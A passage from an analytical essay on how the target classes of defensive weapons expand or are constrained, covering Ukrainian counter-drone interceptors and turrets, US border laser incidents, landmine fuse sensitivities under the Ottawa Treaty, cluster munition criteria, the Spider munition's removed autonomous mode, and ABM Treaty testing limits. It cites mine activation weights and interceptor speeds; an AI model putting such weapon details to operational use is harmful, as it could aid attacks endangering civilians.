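The makers of interceptor drones have mostly responded to jet drones by building new hardware. *Ukrainian Sting interceptor drones destroy jet-powered Shaheds for first time* (Cherevko, 2025) reports that Ukraine's Sting interceptor shot down several Geran-3 jet drones on the night of 29 November 2025. A faster version, the Sting S, was nearing mass production by September 2026. The company Skyfall designed its P1-SUN JetKiller for the Geran-3 and Geran-4, and *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV* (Rozouvan) gives it a top speed of 370 km/h. By early October, JetKillers had also destroyed two Geran-5s. The Geran-5 was not one of the models the JetKiller was designed for, but it is the same kind of target, a one-way attack drone.

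These successes haven't solved Ukraine's problem. Farrell writes that most existing interceptors are too slow and that a shortage of cheap jet engines in the West probably rules out building enough jet-powered ones. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that a third of Russia's jet drones evaded interception in October, and that a Ukrainian brigade says its ground robot shot one down on 23 November. With results like these, commanders will understandably try almost any gun that might work.

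### Khyzhak on a helicopter

Khyzhak carries a 7.62 mm machine gun and 700 rounds. Its makers designed it to be moved and offer it for fixed positions, vehicles, ground robots and unmanned boats. By December 2025 they had released footage of it on a border guard helicopter. In September 2026 a charity that had bought a Khyzhak for Ukrainian aviation published video of one engaging Shahed drones from a helicopter (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds*).

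The target class stayed the same, since Shahed-type drones were already on the ground version's target list, but the setting changed a good deal. A turret on the ground shoots upwards, with sky behind the drone. A helicopter may be level with its target or above it, so bullets that miss can land on whatever lies below and beyond. The cameras may also have to pick out the drone against warm fields and roofs instead of cold sky.

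One usual reason for tolerating close-in guns is that they defend a fixed place whose surroundings the user knows. That reason does not apply to a gun on a helicopter, even if a person confirms each shot. No public record shows that the Ukrainian military assessed the airborne version separately, although it may well have done so.

### Vehicles and soldiers

Khyzhak became known as an anti-drone turret only after its official approval, which covered ground targets from the beginning. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's announcement, *Fire on ground and aerial targets*, says the turret can track and engage "targets on the ground or in the air" at small-arms ranges. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Ministry codifies Khyzhak combat module that can fire while moving*, dates the approval to 14 July 2025 (Espreso's date of July 2024 appears to be a mistake).

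So the approved class C is wider than the automatic profile P. The makers describe software that detects and follows aerial targets, and they don't advertise automatic recognition of soldiers or vehicles. But an operator ordered to shoot at a soldier could aim the gun through its cameras and fire, as with any remote-controlled machine gun, without a new model, file or approval.

Khyzhak would need a new target library to find soldiers by itself. The hardware would hardly be an obstacle, because its thermal cameras, light machine gun and 800-metre range closely match the specification of South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun.

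There is no evidence that anyone has used Khyzhak this way. The published footage and the reports on the units that have it are about drones. That is weak evidence of restraint, since a brigade has good reason to publicise a drone kill and less reason to film its gun shooting at infantry. It is also possible that crews under constant drone attack need the gun for drones.

There is even less evidence of Sky Sentinel being used against ground targets. Neither the army nor the developers list them, and no report describes the turret firing at people or vehicles. Its developers have said that future variants will have "broader mission profiles", which might only mean a longer range. A heavy machine gun can damage a lorry if the mount lets it point low enough. But Sky Sentinel would also need new recognition software to engage ground targets automatically, and there are no Russian soldiers within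 range of a turret on a Kyiv bridge.

Reports of turrets that shoot at people concern other models. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new remote turret trades heavy machine gun for twin AK-74s* describes the ShaBlya, which Ukrainian troops have used since 2014 against enemy personnel and light targets. The operator chooses how it fires. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has built twin-Kalashnikov turret for cheap ground robots* reports that Ukraine's Security Service has used such a robot to destroy Russian ambushes. Neither began as a counter-drone weapon. These examples show that an army with plenty of turrets built for infantry fighting has little need to use its drone defences for that purpose.

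Sellers are less careful about the distinction. In an announcement in the trade publication Defense and Munitions, the American company Allen Control Systems promises that Bullfrog, its counter-drone robotic gun, can make precise engagements "at any target". This is marketing and doesn't prove such use. Smart Shooter's aiming technology, which is used in the West Bank turrets, is still the best-documented example of the same technology targeting both drones and people.

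Interceptor drones could in principle dive on a parked vehicle. The JetKiller's 500-gram payload is small but could injure someone nearby. The reports on Sting and JetKiller mention no ground strikes, and using an expensive, fast interceptor for one would be wasteful when Ukraine has cheaper attack drones. The clearest conversion was from attack to defense. Defense Express reported in October that Ukraine had adapted the Bars, a jet-powered "missile-drone" that had struck Moscow, to shoot down jet Shaheds.

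| System | Earlier stated targets | Later use | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Sentinel | Drones and cruise missiles | Jet drones, including the Geran-5 | Growth within one class |
| P1-SUN JetKiller | Geran-3 and Geran-4 | Geran-5 | Growth within one class |
| Khyzhak | Ground and air targets | Shaheds, from a helicopter | New setting |
| Bars | Targets on the ground | Jet drones | New class, through adaptation |

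### Europe's drone wall

In September 2025, after Russian drones flew into Poland, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, backed a "drone wall" along the European Union's eastern border. The name suggested sensors and interceptors that would keep drones out.

About a month after the drone wall became a headline proposal, the Commission's *Defence Readiness Roadmap 2030*, published that October, turned the idea into a European Drone Defence Initiative. The roadmap still called for a network to detect, track and neutralise drones, but it added the ability to hit ground targets with precision drone strikes.

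There is a sensible military argument for this. Shooting down drones one at a time puts the defender at a disadvantage if the attacker can keep launching them, and a strike on the launch site stops many at once. Governments can also buy separate drones for separate jobs, so the addition doesn't mean that a turret on the Polish border will start firing at lorries. Although the programme's purpose grew, a particular weapon may keep the same target class.

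The label "drone defence" still matters because voters and parliaments judge defensive weapons differently from strike weapons. A government that obtains money for drone defence can now spend it on either. The airframe of Ukraine's Bars, for example, can serve both purposes.

### Lasers over Texas

On the night of 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, then lifted it within hours. Administration officials said that drones belonging to Mexican cartels had crossed the border. The Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use an anti-drone laser nearby before the closure. According to other press reports, at least one object the laser engaged turned out to be a party balloon.

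Two weeks later, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, south-east of El Paso. In a joint statement, the agencies referred to a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace.

If these reports are right, both incidents were misidentifications. The intended class was hostile or unauthorised drones, and nobody had decided to add balloons or the government's own aircraft to it. The second incident is like the friendly-drone case in the speed-gate example, and a shared list of the government's own flights could have prevented it. There is no sign that either laser chose its target without a person, so neither incident is much evidence about autonomous fire.

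However, the military weapon was now operating in airspace with airliners, hobby drones and balloons, where an unidentified object is much less likely to be hostile than one over Kyiv.

In November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone technology in the United States. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the FAA will quickly assess the safety risks of proposed systems, supply data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The FAA can restrict the airspace if it still wants more protection.

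This should help with the coordination failure at El Paso. The published summary gives the FAA no explicit power to veto a weapon, so the FAA's strongest stated remedy is to move civilian aircraft out of the way, which is roughly what it did in February. The summary also includes no standard for identifying a drone before firing at it, and identification apparently failed twice in Texas. The full agreement may contain such a standard, but the agencies have not released the text, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Vincent that the department had nothing to add.

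The agreement came as the Pentagon was speeding up its approvals of counter-drone weapons. In the announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the southern border as proof that high-energy lasers can be deployed "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". Pilots were unable to land at El Paso in February, which may cast doubt on the word "safely".

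## Mines, whose target class is set by the fuse and by treaty

Armies guarded borders and camps with mines long before anyone built a sentry gun. Once armed, a mine goes off without a further human decision. Mines are therefore the oldest automatic perimeter weapon, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes them. States have also done more to fix the target class of mines by law than that of ship guns, interceptors or sentry guns. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Treaty) forbids mines that people set off and permits mines that vehicles set off, but it is difficult to apply to mines that both people and vehicles can set off.

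### How a fuse picks out a target

A simple mine has no computer, so its fuse alone determines its target profile. In March 2001 the ICRC brought experts to Geneva to examine the fuses on anti-vehicle mines and assess whether a person could trigger each one. The figures below come from the ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001).

| Fuse | What sets it off | Can a person do it? |
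|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Weight on a plate, as little as 10 to 50 kg on some vehicle mines | Yes, at those settings |
| Tripwire | A pull of 1 to 4 kg | Yes |
| Breakwire | A footstep that snaps a fine wire or crushes a fibre-optic cable | Yes |
| Tilt rod | A push of 1.5 to 21 kg that tips a mast by 20 to 36 degrees | Yes |
| Magnetic | A large mass of metal, and the change in magnetic field as it passes | Unlikely |
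| Acoustic or seismic | Engine noise or ground vibration | In theory, but the experts knew of no mine that relied on either alone |
| Passive infrared | Heat | Only if the fuse is badly made, since engines and bodies give off different heat |

The experts looked for a weight that separates people from vehicles, starting from the lightest military transport they could think of, a dispatch rider on a motorbike. They estimated 75 kg for a soldier with weapon and equipment and 100 to 150 kg for the motorbike, a total of 175 to 225 kg. Some of them strongly recommended that no vehicle mine fire at less than 150 kg, twice the soldier's weight. Some mines already meet that standard. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) lists one Argentine mine that needs 150 to 250 kg and another that needs 300 kg.

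Weight alone may not reliably distinguish a vehicle from a person, because a vehicle spreads its load over a larger area than a foot does. For example, a light tracked vehicle that presses on the ground with 0.3 kg per square centimetre would put 60 kg on a plate of 200 square centimetres, less than a soldier stepping on it. One existing mine deals with this by requiring 150 to 200 kg spread over a 300 mm section of the fuse. Some experts also warned that a legal minimum activation weight would prompt armies to build vehicles that press more lightly. Others answered that nobody would rebuild a whole fleet to get under a mine's threshold, which seems right.

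Soldiers can also change a mine's target profile by hand. The TMRP-6, a vehicle mine in Croatian and Slovenian stocks, normally works by pressure, and according to its manual, a person cannot set it off that way. When soldiers expect tanks, they attach a tilt rod so that the mine fires under any part of a vehicle's width, not only under a wheel or track. But Croatia's rods fire at 1.3 to 1.7 kg, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006), so a child can set off a mine fitted with one. A soldier who attaches the rod therefore changes the mine's target class, just as a technician changes an autonomous weapon's by loading a new target library.

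Fuses that combine several sensors are much less likely to be set off by people, but they still can't distinguish an enemy. The experts thought a magnetic fuse would almost certainly fire under a civilian car or tractor, and the Mine Ban Treaty doesn't forbid that.

### What Article 2 covers

In Article 1 of the treaty, as reproduced by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 2 defines such a mine as one that will disable, wound or kill someone and is "designed to be exploded" by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The definition depends on what makes the mine explode and does not mention the mine's name, the orders of the officer who laid it or whether the victim is a soldier.

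The same mine can therefore be legal or illegal depending on how it fires. For example, the treaty allows soldiers to set off a Claymore, which throws steel fragments in one direction, by command but not to connect it to a tripwire, as Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* explains.

Article 2 also makes an exception for vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tries to lift or disarm the mine. Armies often fit these devices, and because a person sets them off, the definition might have covered every mine that has one. The negotiators therefore added that a mine meant for vehicles does not count as anti-personnel merely because it has an anti-handling device. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) called this sentence "the major weakness in the treaty" during the Oslo talks.

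The treaty limits the exception by defining an anti-handling device as one that reacts to tampering or another *intentional* disturbance, but no sensor can measure intention. Some of these devices use a mercury switch that closes when the mine tilts by more than 20 to 40 degrees, whether an enemy engineer moves it or a farmer's plough catches the casing. At the 2001 meeting, the experts had difficulty recommending any design that would react to the engineer and ignore the farmer. Brazil has concluded that the treaty bans the mine if an unintentional act can set off the device.

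### Purpose or trigger

A larger dispute concerns vehicle mines whose main fuse a person can set off. The question is whether a mine intended to destroy trucks, but fitted with a tripwire that any passer-by can pull, was "designed" to be exploded by a person. Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's research project, recorded governments' positions as of May 2006.

| What decides | States | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
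| The actual trigger: the treaty bans any mine that a person's unintentional act can set off | Argentina, Australia, Austria, Bolivia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, Macedonia, Mexico, Mozambique, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Switzerland, Yemen, Zambia | ICRC, ICBL |
| The designer's purpose: the treaty does not cover vehicle mines | Denmark, France, Japan, United Kingdom | None listed |

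The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collects the arguments. It adds the Czech Republic to the states that think a mine's purpose determines its classification, and it shows that Japan mainly wanted to move the question to the talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

An earlier protocol to the CCW covered only mines "primarily" designed to be set off by people, and the negotiators in Oslo left that word out. Norway infers that they meant to include mines that also have a second function. The ICRC adds that design is not the same as intent, because a mine that a person can easily set off was designed that way. It also calls the opposite reading absurd, because that reading would forbid killing a person with a small charge but allow it with a much larger one. New Zealand warned of a loophole that would let a state lay mines as sensitive as it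 liked by saying they were meant for vehicles.

Britain replied that "designed to" does not mean "capable of". A rule against everything a person could conceivably set off would cover all mines, and perhaps all munitions. France said that defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design would go against the law of armed conflict. Britain also asked for evidence that these fuses were causing a significant humanitarian problem and said nobody had presented any.

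Britain was right that "capable of" has no natural limit. But the ICRC asked only whether a person can *easily* set off the mine, and a numerical limit can settle that. Zambia's 2003 law, for example, treats any mine as anti-personnel if a tripwire, a breakwire or a weight of less than 150 kg can detonate it. The French objection misses the ICRC's point, because the ICRC also judges a mine by its design and treats the fuse as the best evidence of that design.

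In the terms of the speed-gate example, Norway and the ICRC read Article 2 as a rule about P, the things that trigger the weapon, while Britain and France read it as a rule about C, the things its makers want to hit. An inspector can test P with a set of weights, but can learn C only by asking the owner. The Norwegian reading is therefore much better for anyone who wants a limit that outsiders can check, provided that somebody specifies a threshold for the trigger, which the treaty does not.

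The two camps agreed more about fuses than about the law. Britain accepted that the treaty bans a mine if any part of its purpose is to be set off by a person, and it had told the CCW talks that tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods were unacceptable on anti-tank mines. Hungary withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service. Sweden, which had not taken a formal view on the law, forbade its soldiers to take two types of mine out of storage without removing the tripwires. But Landmine Monitor found a Czech company still offering mines with a tripwire fuse for sale.

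Canada's statute goes further than the treaty's wording. According to Justice Canada, it covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. The word "altered" covers a mine that a soldier has fitted with a tilt rod, whatever its manufacturer intended. That may be the most useful word in any of these laws for a weapon whose target library can change every month.

### The five conditions for cluster munitions

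When states negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, they relied less on a single word. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that avoids indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions, and it states the required features. They appear in *definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), on the British government's legislation site:

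1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not exploded.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

A munition must meet all five criteria to escape the ban. Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* gives the example of a weapon that has fewer than ten submunitions but is still banned because they do not each detect a single target. A government cannot avoid the ban by renaming the weapon, as New Zealand feared governments would do with mines, because anyone with a sample can count and weigh the submunitions and check for the required electronics.

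The third condition comes closest to a rule on target class, and it is the hardest to check. It again depends on what the weapon is "designed to" do, so an inspector would have to examine the sensor and its software. It also limits the number of targets without saying what they may be. For example, an artillery shell could meet all five conditions with two six-kilogram submunitions that each search for the shape and heat of a tank. It would still meet them if the army loaded a new target library that also contained lorries and buses. Other laws forbid attacking a bus full of civilians, but the shell's status under this definition would stay the same. The conditions limit how widely the weapon scatters explosives and how long they stay dangerous, which were the harms that worried the negotiators.

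The convention does not ban launchers, because most of them can fire both forbidden and permitted munitions. This avoided the kind of dispute that arose under the INF Treaty, which did ban launchers, when Russia and the United States disagreed about what a set of identical launch cells in Romania could fire.

### Spider, and a function the Army deleted

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it removed a mine-like function from Spider, a networked munition that the US Army developed to replace older anti-personnel mines. A Spider field has up to 63 control units, each with six small grenade launchers and a web of tripwires. When someone touches a wire, the system alerts a soldier at a remote station, who decides whether to fire.

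The original Spider could also fire without that soldier. The Pentagon told Congress in 2001 that "target activation" was a software feature that let the operator set the munition to fire when its tripwire was triggered. It added that the service chiefs considered the system insufficient without this feature, partly because of electronic countermeasures, meaning that an enemy might jam the radio link. The 2007 edition of DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* still describes a control station from which a soldier could direct the munitions "to act autonomously (if authorized)". The safeguard at that time was therefore the need for authorisation, much like the password on South Korea's Super aEgis II.

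Congress did not trust Spider's autonomous mode. Human Rights Watch (2006) reported that a Senate bill of that year would have stopped the purchase of any weapon designed to be set off by its victim. In its next annual report, DOT&E recorded that the Army had removed the autonomous capability "due to congressional interest and FY08 budget actions". *ICBL Releases New Annual Landmine Report*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, dates the Pentagon's announcement to September 2008. The Army kept Spider and dropped only the autonomous mode, so POGO overstates the change when it describes the Pentagon as giving up plans to produce the system.

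In May 2008 the military's requirements council also revised Spider's target for enemy casualties to match what the weapon could achieve with a soldier in control. Under the old target, Spider would have fallen short in every test, and the programme office would have had a standing reason to ask for the function back.

In 2007 testers found that jamming affected soldiers' control of the field, and in 2009 DOT&E judged that the loss of autonomous fire reduced their ability to fight with Spider. The Army paid for two years of research into ways to make up for the loss. But in May 2010 soldiers achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 test missions, and DOT&E called the operator-only Spider effective and lethal. The service chiefs had been too pessimistic, at least about performance in tests. Spider's more serious problem was a safety feature that permanently disables a unit when someone tampers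 with it. In the same test, this feature disabled 22 of 43 new units that nobody had tampered with.

The testers' report for 2018 still describes an operator controlling every munition, so the mode stayed out for at least ten years. Removing it meant that a platoon under attack could not switch it on, whereas a promise not to use it would have depended on each commander in each emergency. The barrier was not permanent, because programmers could write the deleted code again, and the public reports do not say whether the Army removed any hardware.

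The policy around Spider has since loosened. In December 2025, a memo from Hegseth's Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Pentagon, cancelled the previous limits on anti-personnel mines. It dropped all geographic restrictions and let regional commanders approve the mines' use, but it kept the ban on mines that stay live indefinitely and required every mine to destroy itself within 30 days. Those rules limit how long a mine stays dangerous but don't specify who may set it off. The memo does not mention Spider. To bring back the old mode, the Army would have to pay for the software and test it again. This is a modest obstacle, but a larger one than if the Army had only promised not to use the mode and then cancelled that promise.

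### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations, but Article 20 lets a party withdraw six months after giving notice. According to the American Society of International Law, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Finland gave notice too. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of withdrawals from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The dates of joining below are from Delval and Rogers (2025), in *Legality and Reality*.

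| State | Joined | Exit took effect | Years as a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | 22 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | 21 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | 20 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | 14 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | 13 |

All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine on a huge scale. Their governments argue that they cannot give up a weapon that a likely attacker uses freely. Critics object that mines mostly hurt people other than the attacker. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites Landmine Monitor's count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 84% of them were civilians.

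The limit lasted between 13 and 22 years in these states and then took six months to undo. They withdrew when they came to expect a Russian invasion, which is when a limit on weapons matters most. Ukraine, without waiting for the exit procedure, says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Under Article 20, a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over.

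Some evidence points the other way. The treaty still has 162 parties. Most of them face no threat like Russia, so their staying proves little, but Norway also borders Russia and has not left. The states that left did so openly, rather than staying in and relabelling their anti-personnel mines as vehicle mines, which the British and French reading might have made tempting. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave, and every other party had six months' warning. Nobody outside the US Navy had such warning when it added boats and helicopters to Phalanx's targets.

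The treaty's physical effects have also outlasted its legal ones. Poland had dismantled its entire stockpile by 2016, according to Sandboxx, a military news site, so leaving the treaty did not give it any mines. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, says only that leaving makes it possible to start planning to bring mines back. *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (Reuters, 2025) reported that Finland and Lithuania were set to begin making their own mines in 2026.

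## The ABM Treaty and the upgrading of air defences

Most of the states that took sides over the Mine Ban Treaty classify a mine by what sets it off. In the ABM Treaty, signed twenty-five years earlier, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to judge defensive missiles partly by what each side had tested them against.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It limited defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range rockets that carry nuclear warheads. Both governments expected that if one side built a nationwide defence, the other would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors in each. It did not limit anti-aircraft missiles.

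An obvious way round the treaty was to upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to hit warheads. The Soviet Union had thousands of these missiles, many of them around cities, so a successful upgrade would have given it a nationwide defence without any extra ABM launchers. In Article VI(a), each side therefore promised not to give its other missiles, launchers and radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "not to test them in an ABM mode". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) quotes the clause and traces the long argument over it. In effect, the treaty allowed the target class of air defences to include aircraft and short-range missiles, but not strategic ones.

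### Why the negotiators chose testing

Outsiders can hardly check the first promise. Whether an anti-aircraft missile could hit a warhead depends on its motor, fuse, radar and computer, and satellite photographs reveal little about any of them. But outsiders can watch a test, because a strategic missile flies thousands of kilometres, climbs above the horizon of foreign radars and sends measurements to its engineers by radio.

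Armed forces also hesitate to rely on a weapon that they have never fired at its intended target. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the treaty's joint commission, made this point at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), where he listed lower reliability among the disadvantages of cheating because a cheater cannot test a system in the best way. An untested upgrade might still work, so a ban on testing could not rule out that one side would try it in wartime, but the ban could make it hard for either side to plan on its working.

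Each side monitored the other from a distance with its own equipment, which the treaty called "national technical means of verification". The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Satellites photographed launchers and radars, ground and ship radars tracked missiles in flight, and listening stations recorded telemetry, the radio signals a missile transmits during a test. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or use deliberate concealment to defeat it.

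One of the American radars was on Shemya Island, at the western end of the Aleutians. While the United States was building it, the Soviet Union suggested that it was an ABM radar in a location the treaty prohibited. The suspicion was understandable, since a radar that can track warheads to verify a treaty could also help to shoot them down.

Disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. It had no power to order anything, but each government could use it to describe what it had seen and ask for an explanation before making a public accusation. By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union had raised several. One Soviet complaint was that shelters over American missile silos hid the work underneath. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, but they cut the shelters' size by almost half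 and stopped using them in 1979.

### The SA-5 radar

The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". On 7 April 1972 the American delegation read out its own interpretation, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A missile would count as tested in an ABM mode if it flew against a target with a strategic missile's trajectory, flew higher than any air defence needs, or flew in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same test range. A radar would count if it measured a strategic-type target re-entering the atmosphere. But the Americans exempted radars used for "range safety or instrumentation", which keep a test safe or record how it went.

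In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw a radar for the SA-5, a long-range Soviet anti-aircraft missile, that appeared to be tracking strategic missiles as they came down towards an ABM test range. This fitted both the rule and the exemption. The Soviets might have been measuring their own missiles' accuracy, preparing to upgrade the SA-5, or collecting data for a new weapon that could hit both aircraft and warheads.

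The United States raised the matter at a special session of the commission in early 1975. Graybeal ranked it the most important of the eight American questions. He defended the delay by saying that a government should be sure of its facts before it complains, and he said the Americans had managed to ask without revealing how they knew.

The Soviet Union replied that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit instrumentation. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press article, the Soviets said they were only testing the missile's navigation system. The radar activity stopped soon afterwards.

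This was probably the treaty's best result on upgrades, although it does not show who was right. The Soviets might have stopped because the Americans had caught them, because they had finished, or because the data were not valuable enough to justify a dispute. The State Department argued in a report printed with the Senate hearing that an upgrade would have needed much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5, and that no such changes had followed. The Americans could therefore be fairly confident that the missile had not been upgraded, even without knowing what the radar had been for.

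The case also exposed a mistake in the American statement. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the senators that the Soviets had defended themselves in terms that matched the American exemption, though they never mentioned it. "That one may have hurt us," Graybeal said. Unilateral statements also did little to restrain the Soviets. In 1972 the United States announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile, but the Soviet Union still deployed the larger SS-19.

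On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an agreed definition. Its text was still secret in 2000, but *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) set out part of it. The exemption now applied only to radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment". On a plain reading, an SA-5 radar would no longer qualify, because it was built for air defence. The two sides also agreed that a strategic missile merely passing through a radar's field of view would not count as a test, so neither could accuse the other of testing just because a radar happened to be pointing at a missile. A further understanding in 1985 dealt with the use of air-defence radars at ABM test ranges.

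### The SA-12 and Patriot

The accusations continued after the definition was agreed. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a congressman's charge that the Soviets had twice tested the radar of a newer system, the SA-10, in an ABM mode. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* alleged that they had repeatedly tested anti-aircraft missiles above 100,000 feet (about 30 km).

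Interception height alone is weak evidence of a violation. In 1972 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told the Senate that non-ABM tests should keep target speeds below 2 km/s and interception heights below 40 km. The United States later used this "Foster Box" to screen its own tests. It gave tests outside the box a further review under the 1978 definition, but did not automatically treat them as violations.

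The SA-12 was a harder case because Soviet engineers had designed it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. In the 1980s the Pentagon suspected that it could also stop the Pershing II, an American missile with a range of about 1,800 km, and perhaps some strategic missiles. The 1972 agreements did not count the Pershing II as a strategic missile, but they did cover the SS-N-5, a Soviet submarine-launched missile with a range of only 1,400 km. A defence against regional missiles could therefore also work against some strategic ones, even if its owner did not intend it to.

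The US Army gave Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft weapon, a similar role against short-range missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had limited success against Iraq's Scuds, even though they were much slower than most strategic missiles. This persuaded many in Washington that the US needed a better defence, and the Clinton administration then had to consider whether one would break the treaty. If a range of 1,400 km was enough to make a missile strategic, any weapon tested against a missile like China's CSS-2, a regional missile with a range of 3,500 km, would be an ABM system.

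### The agreements of 1997

The United States opened talks in late 1993 by proposing that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated the ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 km/s. Russia wanted to include interceptors that might have this ability, even if no one had demonstrated it. It proposed limits of 3 km/s on the target's speed, 3,500 km on the target's range and 3 km/s on the interceptor's own speed.

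The limit on interceptors would have allowed the US Army's new THAAD missile, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s, but ruled out a Navy plan to put a small homing warhead on a Standard Missile with a speed of 4.3 to 4.8 km/s. That plan led to the SM-3.

On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreements that together covered all defences against non-strategic missiles. The terms below come from the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and *Second Agreed Statement* (1997).

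| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's top speed | 3 km/s or less | More than 3 km/s |
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors based in space | Not covered | Banned |
| Legal effect of keeping to the test limits | The weapon automatically complies with Article VI(a) | Each government must still judge the weapon under the treaty and the 1978 definition |

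A country could thus build an interceptor faster than 3 km/s, but it could not claim automatic clearance for it. Russia obtained some reassurance in return. The parties agreed that these defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces or be deployed against each other, and that their number and location would match the regional missiles they faced. The parties also agreed to exchange information and to discuss doubts in the commission.

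At their Helsinki summit that March, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had also declared that neither side planned to build land-based or air-launched interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Nor did either side plan tests against missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These were statements of intention, which either government could change.

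Two detailed definitions made evasion harder. If a country tested a missile "even once" against a ballistic target, it had to treat that missile as an interceptor in all its launches. The parties would also measure speed relative to the rotating Earth, as a radar on the ground does. Otherwise they could have argued about whether to add the speed of the Earth's rotation, which is nearly 0.5 km/s at the equator.

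### Checking the two target limits against each other

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a few minutes and then coasts, so its range depends mainly on how fast it is going when the engine stops. The lowest speed v that will carry it a given distance is

v² = (2GM/R) × s/(1+s), where s = sin(range/2R).

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and the angle is in radians. The formula ignores air resistance and assumes that the missile reaches full speed at ground level.

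The square root of 2GM/R is 11.2 km/s, the speed needed to escape from the Earth. For a range of 3,500 km, range/2R is 3,500/12,742, or 0.275, and its sine, s, is 0.271. Then s/(1+s) is 0.213, and its square root is 0.462. Multiplying that by 11.2 km/s gives a speed of 5.2 km/s.

| Range | What it corresponds to | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 420 km | The Foster Box's speed limit | 2.0 km/s |
| 1,400 km | SS-N-5 submarine missile | 3.5 km/s |
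| 3,500 km | CSS-2, and the 1997 limit | 5.2 km/s |
| 5,500 km | Shortest land-based strategic missile under the 1972 agreements | 6.1 km/s |
| 10,000 km | A typical intercontinental missile | 7.2 km/s |

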